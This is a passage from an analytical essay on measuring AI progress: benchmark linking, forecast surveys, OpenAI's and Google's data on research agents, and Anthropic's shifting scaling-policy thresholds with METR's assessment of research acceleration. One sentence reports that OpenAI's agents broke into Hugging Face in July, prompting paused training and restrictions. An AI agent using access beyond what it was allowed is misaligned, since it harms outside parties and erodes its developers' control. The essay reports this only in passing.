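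Lewis offers another explanation for the agreement between the index and the horizons. Many new tests appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. The new tests' slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older tests, or about twice as steep without a correction that pulls the estimates towards zero. METR's suite similarly combines different sets of tasks, and progress appears to speed up at about the point where models finish the SWAA tasks, which take people seconds, and start on the longer HCAST tasks.

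Longer tasks might separate models more sharply because errors add up over many steps. If a model has to get all 20 steps of a task right, raising its success rate on each step from 95% to 99% raises its success rate on the whole task from 36% to 82%. A test of whole tasks would show a gain of 46 points, compared with four on a test of single steps. If the method does not fully allow for this, both measures could bend in 2024 without any change in the pace of progress.

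Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. The newer tests may be more discriminating, and the calculation may have accounted for this correctly. Older tests could also have shallow slopes merely because most recent models score near the top of them. WeirdML doesn't settle the question, since Lewis notes that it is one test with a fairly shallow slope throughout, so his theory predicts no bend. Epoch AI notes that WeirdML allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not recently trained for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

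Lewis has shown that the tests could have produced the acceleration, but not that they did. Epoch AI accepts a narrower claim than its headline suggests, because the three measures that show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Progress on tests of that kind has probably been faster since 2024. The figure of "almost twice as fast" is much less certain, and neither Epoch AI nor METR has shown that it applies to AI in general.

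### An audit of the public record

The index can link tests only where the same models have scores on them. Costa planned to forecast AI milestones from public records but ended up checking whether the records could support such a forecast. His audit covers 62 models up to 12 August 2026, 27 closed and 35 freely downloadable.

Only seven of the 62 models have both an estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon. All 35 downloadable models have a computation estimate, but none has a horizon. Of the closed models, 26 have a horizon, but 19 of those lack a computation estimate, including every closed model from 2026 in the sample. A forecast of task length from computation can therefore use only seven public data points from this sample, none of them from the latest models.

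Costa also counted 71 quantitative results in his records, 52 of which (73%) came from METR's time horizon programme. Those results share tasks, methods and possibly errors, so they are not 52 independent checks on the trend.

One author ran this small audit and chose the models himself. He picked many of them because they had the records he needed to compare computation with capability, which partly explains why METR's results dominate. The 73% therefore applies to his collection, not to AI testing as a whole. The lack of overlap is harder to attribute to his choices, because closed developers now rarely publish their training computation.

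He then tested how well two pairs of tests link. Six models had scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. He fitted a line through the six pairs of scores, using four ways of expressing them:

| Scale for the scores | Slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.98 |
| Probit (a similar curve, from the normal distribution) | 1.04 |
| Percentage points | 1.31 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.98 |

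With a slope of 1, a gain on the old test carries over unchanged to the new one. The slopes describe the same six models but lead to different forecasts. Suppose a model scores 80% on MMLU and 60% on MMLU-Pro, exactly on each line. If its successor reaches 95% on MMLU, the percentage-point line predicts 80% on MMLU-Pro, the logarithmic line 84% and the log-odds line 87%. Log-odds are a natural choice for scores that cannot exceed 100%, but Costa points out that this alone doesn't make them correct. MMLU-Pro also has different questions that require more reasoning, so the two tests may not measure quite the same ability.

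The other pair was METR's versions 1.0 and 1.1, with seven models in common. On a logarithmic scale the slope was 1.206, so each doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponds to 1.206 doublings on the new one. A seven-month doubling time then becomes $7/1.206$, or 5.8 months. The growth over three years changes by much more:

$$2^{36/7} \approx 35 \qquad\qquad 2^{1.206 \times 36/7} \approx 74$$

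A forecaster who predicted 35-fold growth on version 1.0 would have to predict 74-fold growth on version 1.1 to express the same belief about AI. A judge who used version 1.1 without converting the forecast could find it too low by a factor of two, even if it was exactly right on version 1.0.

The estimate of 74-fold growth is very uncertain because it rests on only seven models. The 95% interval for the slope is 1.021 to 1.390, which implies growth of 38-fold to 142-fold. Costa's method also treats the old horizons as exact, and random errors in them would tend to make the estimated slope too low.

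### Designing forecasts that survive a new test

More shared models would make these links more reliable. Costa calculates that detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take about 23 models for the MMLU pair and 31 for METR's versions, if they were as scattered as the ones he had. Choosing the models well reduces that number. For a line through $n$ models, the standard error of the slope is roughly

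$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{\sigma}{s_x\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the scatter around the line and $s_x$ is the spread of the models' scores on the old test. Doubling the spread improves the estimate as much as testing four times as many models.

Testers therefore need to run weak, middling and strong models on both the old and new tests before the old one saturates. Once every new model scores around 97% on the old test, their scores have almost no spread. A very new test may be too hard for all current models, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason. Waiting for stronger models can help. Costa recommends repeatedly testing a fixed panel of freely downloadable models. Anyone can keep a copy of these, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model before the next test exists.

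A forecasting question about the Epoch index needs to name the version, because each recalculation can change the scores of old models. One Epoch AI table gives OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, a score of 146.8, and another gives it 147.1. The question "Will a model released by the end of April 2025 score at least 147?" would resolve "no" with the first table and "yes" with the second. Epoch AI made a larger change on 4 November 2026, when it moved the index to a Bayesian method to estimate uncertainty better, according to its *Our latest work*. The index's name may not be enough to identify the scale either. A page of notes titled *Epoch AI* reports that Anthropic has an internal version with hundreds of mostly private tests, and that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

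Epoch AI publishes the code for its index, so a forecasting question can specify the code and the list of tests as they stood on a given day. Someone could then recalculate that version of the index even after Epoch AI has stopped using it. This would keep the question answerable, although the old tests would eventually saturate.

If a question is meant to follow the index through its revisions, its author can specify in advance how to convert the scores. *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, on the prediction market site Manifold, partly does this. It uses Epoch AI's latest official scores at the end of the year, even if the method or the tests have changed. If the scores "change their meaning", the person resolving the question may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous. Traders know who will decide, but not how large a change would count or what adjustment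 that person would make.

A stricter rule could leave less to judgment by requiring the resolver to fit a straight line to the scores of every model scored under both methods, then use it to convert the original threshold. If the line were new score = 0.9 × old score + 15, for example, a threshold of 170 would become 168. The rule should also set a minimum number of shared models, below which the question is void. Costa's list of what a forecast should report also includes the software around the model, the computation allowed for each answer and how closely the sources depend on each other.

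An old test may still be useful when it is too late to link it to a new one. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* examined how models from one half-year solved questions that the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly. An AI judge compared pairs of correct solutions and assessed which showed more ability. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how 16 newer models would do on harder questions. Their average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that each new model was as able as the average earlier one. The improvement was statistically clear only in programming and cybersecurity, and three other ways of using the solutions did not clearly beat that assumption overall.

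The method did badly when a new kind of model arrived. In early 2025 it underestimated the mathematical ability of five reasoning models by two to three units on the study's scale, but its predictions for three other models were accurate. Hiding the reasoning from the judge roughly halved the error. A forecaster using the method then would have missed much of the improvement in the models behind the disputed acceleration.

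## Performance in real work as the measure, 2026

An index that combines dozens of tests still measures only performance on tests. In 2026, AI companies began publishing data on how well AI agents do tasks from the companies' own researchers, and forecasters started comparing those results with benchmark trends. A survey from around the start of 2025 had already asked people to predict both test scores and effects outside the laboratory.

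### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI compared the median answers with what happened:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 is the human experts' result) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
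| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Most of the benchmark forecasts were close, while the revenue forecast was about half the outcome. This comparison slightly exaggerates the contrast, because a benchmark score cannot pass 100%, so a forecast of 62% can be at most 38 points too low, while revenue has no such limit. Comparing the expected change with the actual change is fairer. By that measure, revenue was still the worst underestimate, but Cybench was not far behind. The median forecaster expected 44% of the rise in revenue, 57% of the rise on Cybench, 74% on OSWorld and 96% on FrontierMath.

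The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. That figure, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times. Starting from $6.4 billion, that growth would have given nearly $22 billion, which is closer but still too low, because revenue grew about 4.8 times in the year.

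Good forecasts of test scores did not help much to predict revenue, which depends on prices, competition and how many firms find a use for the models. The errors were not always in the same direction. Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

AI Digest recruited the respondents mainly through X and its newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, but few had more than five years, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even this very optimistic group underestimated AI revenue. Economists or senior researchers might have forecast it better or worse, and one revenue question over one year isn't enough to show that revenue is generally harder to predict than scores.

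Epoch AI also points out that a high score on RE-Bench proves little about an AI's ability to do real research. The benchmark's tasks are clean, with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code.

### What OpenAI and Google measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published on 6 September 2026, reports that the company's researchers used coding agents between January and August to write code, solve technical problems and monitor training runs, but used them very little for high-level planning.

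An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a human and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can greatly affect the success rate. Suppose agents succeed on 32 tasks out of 100, fail on 38, and have uncertain outcomes on the other 30. The published rate would be 32 out of 70, or 46%, but the true rate could be anything from 32% to 62%.

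OpenAI also announced that it had met a target, set the previous autumn, to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The words "can" and "under human direction" are open to interpretation. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, so a judge who required success without help could have marked the target as missed.

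OpenAI's next report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), did count only success without help. It used a revised method to compare March with October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates in the first two rows below. The horizons come from fitting METR's logistic curve to those rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours taken as the middle of the two ranges.

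| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's tests. The 80% horizon barely changed, but it lies far outside the range of the data, and a small change in one success rate changes it substantially. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would change by only eight minutes.

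Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and on 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The summary in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the second figure as a 75% failure rate. This may overstate failure, because a researcher may have helped the agent finish some of those tasks.

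*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on the model of that name, found that some parts of AI research were becoming automated with humans still involved, but found no significant acceleration of the research process from end to end.

### Naam's comparison

In September, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam had already questioned predictions of runaway AI self-improvement in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026). In November, he used the OpenAI and Google data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong about both present ability and future growth.

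Naam compares horizons at 80% success. He takes a model's score on the Epoch index, converts it to a METR time horizon and divides the result by the horizon in the company's own work. He makes the same comparison with *AI 2027*, and with the best model available anywhere on 1 September:

| Benchmark or forecast | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
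| Converted index score of the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Converted index score of the best model on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The last row corresponds to a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing that by each company's ratio gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes that the company's published success rates imply.

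Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to mark the answers. Real work has vague goals and incomplete instructions, even in computer science. He also finds that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or the converted index scores.

### Testing the gap

Naam's post is a response to critics who doubt that the Epoch index is the right starting point. Converting index points to hours adds uncertainty, but METR has also measured one of OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra, directly and estimates its 50% horizon at about 40 hours. If Astra's 80% horizon is a fifth of that, the average ratio in METR's original study, it is eight hours, or 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was only about a twelfth of the 50% horizon. The same fraction for Astra would give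 3.3 hours, or 17 times OpenAI's figure.

Without the index, the ratio is therefore still in the tens. The ratios above 100 are less certain. The ratio of 133 compares the best model from any company with work done by OpenAI's agents, and the conversion gives that model an 80% horizon more than three times the eight hours estimated for Astra.

A large lead for Anthropic would not solve the main puzzle, because Astra is OpenAI's own model and does far better on METR's tasks than OpenAI's agents do at work. Anthropic may still be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google miss the real frontier. But a lead of 33 times is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate, which would be surprising when the companies' public models were almost level on the Epoch index in September.

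Anthropic may still get more out of AI in its research than its rivals do. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Google found no comparable acceleration in its own research. The difference between the companies may be real, but they also asked different questions.

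The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. A researcher can ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to make an idea work that never could. METR mostly avoids this problem because people have completed most of its tasks. If a share $u$ of real tasks is impossible at every length, the observed success rate is

$$p_{\text{observed}} = (1-u)\,p$$

where $p$ is the success rate on the tasks that someone could complete. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours on possible tasks and an 80% horizon of eight hours. The observed 80% horizon falls quickly as impossible tasks become more common:

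| Share of impossible tasks | Observed 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8 hours |
| 10% | 3.6 hours |
| 18% | 33 minutes |
| 19% | 15 minutes |
| 20% or more | None |

If 19% of tasks were impossible, a model as strong as Astra would appear to have roughly the horizon that Naam finds. Raising that share from 18% to 19% would cancel out more than a doubling of the agent's ability, so the slow growth of the 80% horizon is weak evidence that agents are improving slowly.

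Impossible tasks cannot explain the whole gap, though. The same agent should complete about 91% of possible tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, but OpenAI's agents completed 46% of all tasks in that range without help. For impossible tasks alone to account for the difference, they would have to make up about half of what researchers delegated in that range and nearly 60% in the four-to-eight-hour range. Those shares seem far too high.

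The two measures may differ partly because they count the hours of people who know the code to different degrees. METR uses the time of a skilled newcomer, who took 5 to 18 times as long as a maintainer to fix faults in METR's own software. OpenAI's classifier estimates how long "a human" would take. If its estimates are for an OpenAI researcher who knows the code, a three-hour task at OpenAI could take 15 to 54 hours by METR's standard. At 50% success, Astra's 40 hours is 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. In that case, adjusting for this difference alone would reduce the ratio to between one and four.

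Human help accounts for some of the rest. METR's agents receive complete instructions and work alone. In real work, if a researcher changes a request halfway through or corrects a misunderstanding, the task no longer counts as an unassisted success, even if the agent could have finished it with better instructions.

### Failed forecast or different target

Naam's ratios can be used to separate two kinds of error in *AI 2027*. For OpenAI, the scenario's horizon is 111 times as long as the internal one and the converted benchmark horizon is 33 times as long, so the scenario was ahead of the benchmark by a factor of about 3.4. With Google's figures, the factor is about 2.8. This gap is one of the two errors, an ordinary misjudgment of speed, and it agrees with the authors' own finding that progress on their numerical predictions was slower than they had expected.

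The remaining factor of 33 to 41 is the gap between benchmark tasks and delegated work. It does not mean that METR's trend failed, since horizons on METR's tests have grown faster than Cotra forecast in January, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence. She and Naam could both be right, because her forecast was about METR's tasks and his criticism is about agents in an office.

A forecaster who used METR's chart to predict when agents would reliably do a day's work for a company wrongly assumed that a horizon measured on one kind of task would carry over to another. If the gap between the two horizons were a constant factor, the forecast would be easy to correct. A factor of 33 would delay every milestone by about 18 months at the latest doubling rate, and a factor of 18 by 15 months. A growing gap would be a more serious problem, because the two kinds of work would have different trends. Naam's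 80% horizons suggest that the gap is growing. The 50% horizons implied by OpenAI's figures suggest that it is growing much more slowly, since they double every five months, compared with every 3.6 months for METR's.

Independent evidence indicates that some kinds of research lag behind. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found that frontier agents did poorly at open-ended projects, and METR's tests of judgment gave a similar result. The article leaves open whether this weakness will delay automated research as a whole.

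Agents that are reliable only on short tasks could still greatly speed up research. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak, on average, and they could check and redirect the work as it came in. In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical, so it measures how useful people think agents are rather than how much research they add.

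### What real-work measures lose

Real work supplies new tasks every day, as chat users' votes do, and these tasks include the confusion and missing information that benchmarks tend to leave out. Data from real work are also much closer to the target if the forecast is about AI speeding up research.

The drawback of this measure is that nobody controls which tasks agents receive. Suppose an agent's success rate stays at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks, the rates OpenAI reported. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of its work and coding makes up the rest, its overall success rate rises from 36% to 57% although the agent has not improved. That is almost as large as the rise OpenAI reported for tasks of two to four hours. OpenAI's September report found a notable increase in monitoring work, and the company cautions that changes in what researchers delegate may explain some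 of the higher success rates. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as they come to trust agents, and the success rate can then stay flat while the agents improve.

Events unrelated to ability can also change the mix. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and restricted where researchers could run Astra. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models in one group of training workloads then fell by a further 59% in a week, and most of the freed computing power moved to other models. Research on safety and alignment also grew, partly because of the incident. The workplace therefore differed somewhat between March and October, whereas a fixed test would have been the same in both months.

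Outsiders cannot repeat any of these measurements. OpenAI chose the classifier, the rules for excluding tasks and the dates, and only its staff can read the underlying sessions. Anthropic's index relies partly on ratings that Claude produced. METR got access to internal data at Anthropic, but the company redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam criticises Anthropic for this and praises OpenAI for publishing more, though OpenAI's figures are also self-reported.

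The results are hard to compare between companies because OpenAI's 46% is a share of the tasks in one range that researchers chose to delegate, while Anthropic's 26% is a share of all research and development work, weighted by the time it would take people. If researchers delegated 57% of their work and agents completed 46% of that, agents would have done 26% of the total. The two companies could be in similar positions or very different ones.

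Comparisons over time are also unreliable. OpenAI changed its method between September and November, and it has promised further tracking but given no date for the next report. A forecasting question about its success rate in October 2027 could therefore have to rely on a different measure, or there could be no published figure. OpenAI could reduce this problem by saving a sample of tasks from March, with the code as it was then, and giving them to each new generation of agents. Progress on that sample would not depend on which tasks researchers delegate later, but the sample would be another fixed test that agents would eventually saturate.

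## Capability thresholds in company safety policies, 2023 to 2026

AI companies also use measures of capability to decide what precautions their own models need. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a company or law requires extra safeguards or duties. Under company policies, if a model reaches the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and it uses an evaluation to determine whether the model has done so. Like a forecast, a threshold has a target (the danger), a measure (the evaluation) and a value that meets it, but it has no date because it applies whenever a model reaches that level. On forecasting sites, someone other than the forecaster usually settles a question, whereas a company writes its own threshold, chooses the evaluation and interprets the result.

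Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company first checks whether a new model is "notably more capable" than the last one it fully tested. If so, staff run a full set of tests and write a report arguing that the model is still well below every threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the argument succeeds. If it fails, the company has to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold, even if no test has shown that it did.

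One threshold in that version covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Such models require ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections, which guard against misuse by customers and theft by criminals.

### The fourfold trigger

Full testing can take about a month, so Anthropic's policy needs a quicker way to tell when to start. Version 1.0, as quoted in the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. Version 2.0 kept the fourfold rule but extended the interval to six months. Anthropic had completed one round of tests three days late and said the longer interval would avoid rushed work.

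In Version 2.2, effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms, increases by a factor of $K$ when a new model performs as well as the old one would have with $K$ times its training computation. Calculating $K$ therefore requires a curve that relates computation to performance, and the scaling laws for loss provide one. If loss falls as the 0.05 power of computation, as Kaplan and colleagues found, then

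$$K = \left(\frac{L_{\text{old}}}{L_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/0.05} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{old}}}{L_{\text{new}}}\right)^{20}$$

A fall in loss from 2.000 to 1.866 counts as a fourfold increase. If the new model used only twice as much computation, the other factor of two came from better algorithms or data. Because the power is high, an error of 1% in one of the losses changes $K$ by about 20%. Anthropic planned to measure performance on a mix of data relevant to its thresholds, such as code and science, but called the method an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

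The company planned to track effective compute during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. It had no metric for later improvements, such as fine-tuning and better tools, so it tracked them by calendar time, with a limit of six months. InstructGPT had already shown how much training after pretraining can change a model's usefulness, and reasoning models gain much of their ability from such training. The six-month limit was therefore the main safeguard against missing progress made after pretraining.

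Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Larger training runs contributed a factor of 4.2, better algorithms 2.8, and improvements after pretraining 3, though the last figure is an informal estimate. At 35-fold a year, a fourfold increase takes 4.7 months. Without the improvements after pretraining, growth is about 12-fold a year and a fourfold increase takes 6.7 months, so the six-month limit would usually come first.

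### From one researcher's job to the pace of progress

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI research more often than any other. Version 1.0 of its safety policy had a threshold for a model's ability to work on its own, but no separate one for research.

| Version | Date | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Success on more than half of a set of tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours |
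| 2.0 | October 2024 | Automating an entry-level researcher's job, or about 1,000-fold growth in effective compute in a year |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | The same two conditions, now separate levels with different safeguards |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | A model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Replacing all research staff at competitive cost, or doubling the rate of progress for reasons that plausibly include AI |

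The first of these was closest to an ordinary test, but Anthropic chose only five tasks to represent the whole set. A model that can do half of such tasks will pass two or fewer out of five half the time, so a low score was weak evidence of safety. In Version 2.0, the tasks became a checkpoint that triggered more testing instead of automatically requiring ASL-3 protections. Anthropic said it no longer believed that this level of ability needed them.

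The 1,000-fold figure in Version 2.0 is roughly 35 squared, or two years of average growth in one. Without the informal estimate of 3 for improvements after pretraining, the threshold would be about 140-fold. The growth also had to be in the effective compute of "the world's most capable model", so another company's model could have triggered Anthropic's safeguards. Anyone applying this rule would have had to decide which model was the most capable, and exams, chat users' votes and time horizons did not always point to the same one in 2025.

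*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* raises two further objections. First, both outsiders and developers have to infer effective compute from noisy test scores. Second, if a company waits until it has observed 1,000-fold growth over a year, the current rate will probably be higher by then. The policy partly answers the second objection by also counting "projected" growth.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the entry-level researcher and the explicit growth figure. A model crossed the new threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of researchers. Five weeks later, Version 3.1 specified that it meant doubling the rate of improvement. Anthropic described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the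 policy.

The two readings differ widely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which computation and algorithms each improve threefold a year, for ninefold total growth. Doubling this rate of progress means 81-fold growth a year. If computation still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale.

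In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computation for experiments, so its speed grows with the square root of labour. Tripling that speed would then take nine times the labour. If AI doubled researchers' productivity, algorithms would improve 1.4 times as fast and AI as a whole about 1.2 times as fast. Under these assumptions, a company could meet the productivity reading long before it met the other reading.

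Version 3.4 changed the threshold again. The rate of progress must now be double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it had seen sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. The 2018–2024 average is no longer the baseline, so the same progress could meet the threshold in one version but not in another. If the baseline were the 9-fold growth in the company's example, 100-fold growth in a year would be enough, though it is only a tenth of what Version 2.2 required.

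The July revision also settled a case the earlier wording left open. Suppose progress without AI tools would have slowed to half its old rate, and the tools bring it back to normal. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend may simply continue. In the policy, Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, and acknowledges that this has been difficult to define in measurable terms.

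### When the evaluations saturated

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model was below the research thresholds if it could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, since such a model could not automate a researcher's job either. This test worked only while models failed the tasks. By February 2026, METR's estimate of the best model's 50% horizon had passed eight hours. METR used different tasks, so its estimate does not show when models passed Anthropic's checkpoint, but tasks of this length were clearly becoming too easy to rule out the research thresholds.

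According to the LessWrong user wunan, one of the system cards that Anthropic publishes with new models said that all the company's evaluations of AI research ability were close to saturation. It also reported a survey of employees who used the model heavily. The median respondent said the model doubled their output, and the mean estimate was more than threefold. Taken literally, the median would have met the productivity reading of Version 3.0. But a reply in the same thread, citing an earlier METR study, points out that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

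In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate an entry-level researcher's job, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". The company had therefore promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

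Version 3.0 made broader risk reports a regular requirement. METR (2026) reviewed the first report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. METR said the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

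Anthropic also began tracking its progress with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR calls AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a test for acceleration that fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. A ratio of 2 means the index rose twice as fast after that date. Anthropic thus replaced tests of what a model can do with a measure of how quickly its models were improving, so the threshold now depended on the units of an index.

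### METR's assessment in autumn 2026

METR sent staff into Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to estimate how much AI was speeding up its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

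The results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's estimate that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. The main public evidence is the slope ratio on AECI. Bot Mutiny gives these figures:

| Estimate | Change in the rate of progress |
|---|---|
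| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Values that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 times |

These figures cannot show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold of 2, because even the main interval extends well below and well above it.

The difference between 1.9 and 1.4 could matter a great deal. METR's two explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, offers a third explanation, that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same one-off gain from training models to reason that OpenAI saw a year earlier. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's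 did not speed up until late 2025.

This would also explain the lower figure for all developers, because their baseline already includes OpenAI's acceleration. METR's time horizons are also consistent with a modest change across the industry. Horizons now double 1.7 times as fast as Greenblatt estimated for 2024 and 1.2 times as fast as in 2025, though these ratios are rough because the task suites differ.

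METR is less certain about the cause of the acceleration than about its speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but this figure does not cover late 2025, when other factors probably mattered more. Therefore, nostalgebraist's explanation of how the acceleration began could still be right. METR's reasons for thinking that AI now sustains it are in the redacted material, which Anthropic said could help other developers move faster.

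### What "twice as fast" assumes

A slope ratio of 2 means that progress doubled in speed only if the index is an interval scale, on which every point represents the same amount of improvement. Suppose an index rises by 15 points in one year, from 100 to 115, and by 30 in the next, to 145. If points above 115 each represent 30% less improvement than those below, the true speed ratio is 1.4, and if they represent 30% more, it is 2.6.

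The definition in Version 3.4 requires as much progress in one year as the baseline would produce in two. It does not mention points, but someone still has to judge whether this year's improvement, from a high starting level, equals two earlier years' improvement from a lower one. The old definition had a more natural unit, since a tenfold increase in computation is the same factor at any level. But nobody can observe effective compute directly, and converting test scores into it requires a curve that may be wrong.

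METR deals with this partly by limiting its estimate to well-specified tasks rather than all AI research. It also tries other ways of analysing the scores, gives a final range wider than the statistical interval, and uses other evidence, most of it redacted. These steps make the estimate more credible, but they do not establish that a one-point difference means the same at the top of the index as in the middle.

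The fitted lines are another source of uncertainty. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used an AI model to redraw METR's published chart in several ways. Treating Claude Mythos Preview, a larger model than its predecessors, as a single jump followed by faster growth makes the new slope 1.63 times the old one. Starting the faster growth ten weeks after an early version of Mythos became available makes it 1.69 times. dprkay thinks progress may have been about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. These are quick fits to few points, but they show that a jump is hard to distinguish from a change of slope.

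The same difficulty had appeared in Anthropic's own analysis earlier in the year. Its index had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above the trend. Anthropic left Opus 4.7 out of the slope ratio because it did not set a new record. A test based on record-setting models can therefore show an acceleration while a company's smaller models stay on the old trend.

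News reports dropped some of the qualifications. AP (2026) wrote that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. A reader could take this to mean twice as many models, or faster progress at everything, but METR's estimate was of improvement on tasks with clear answers.

### A threshold met on expectation

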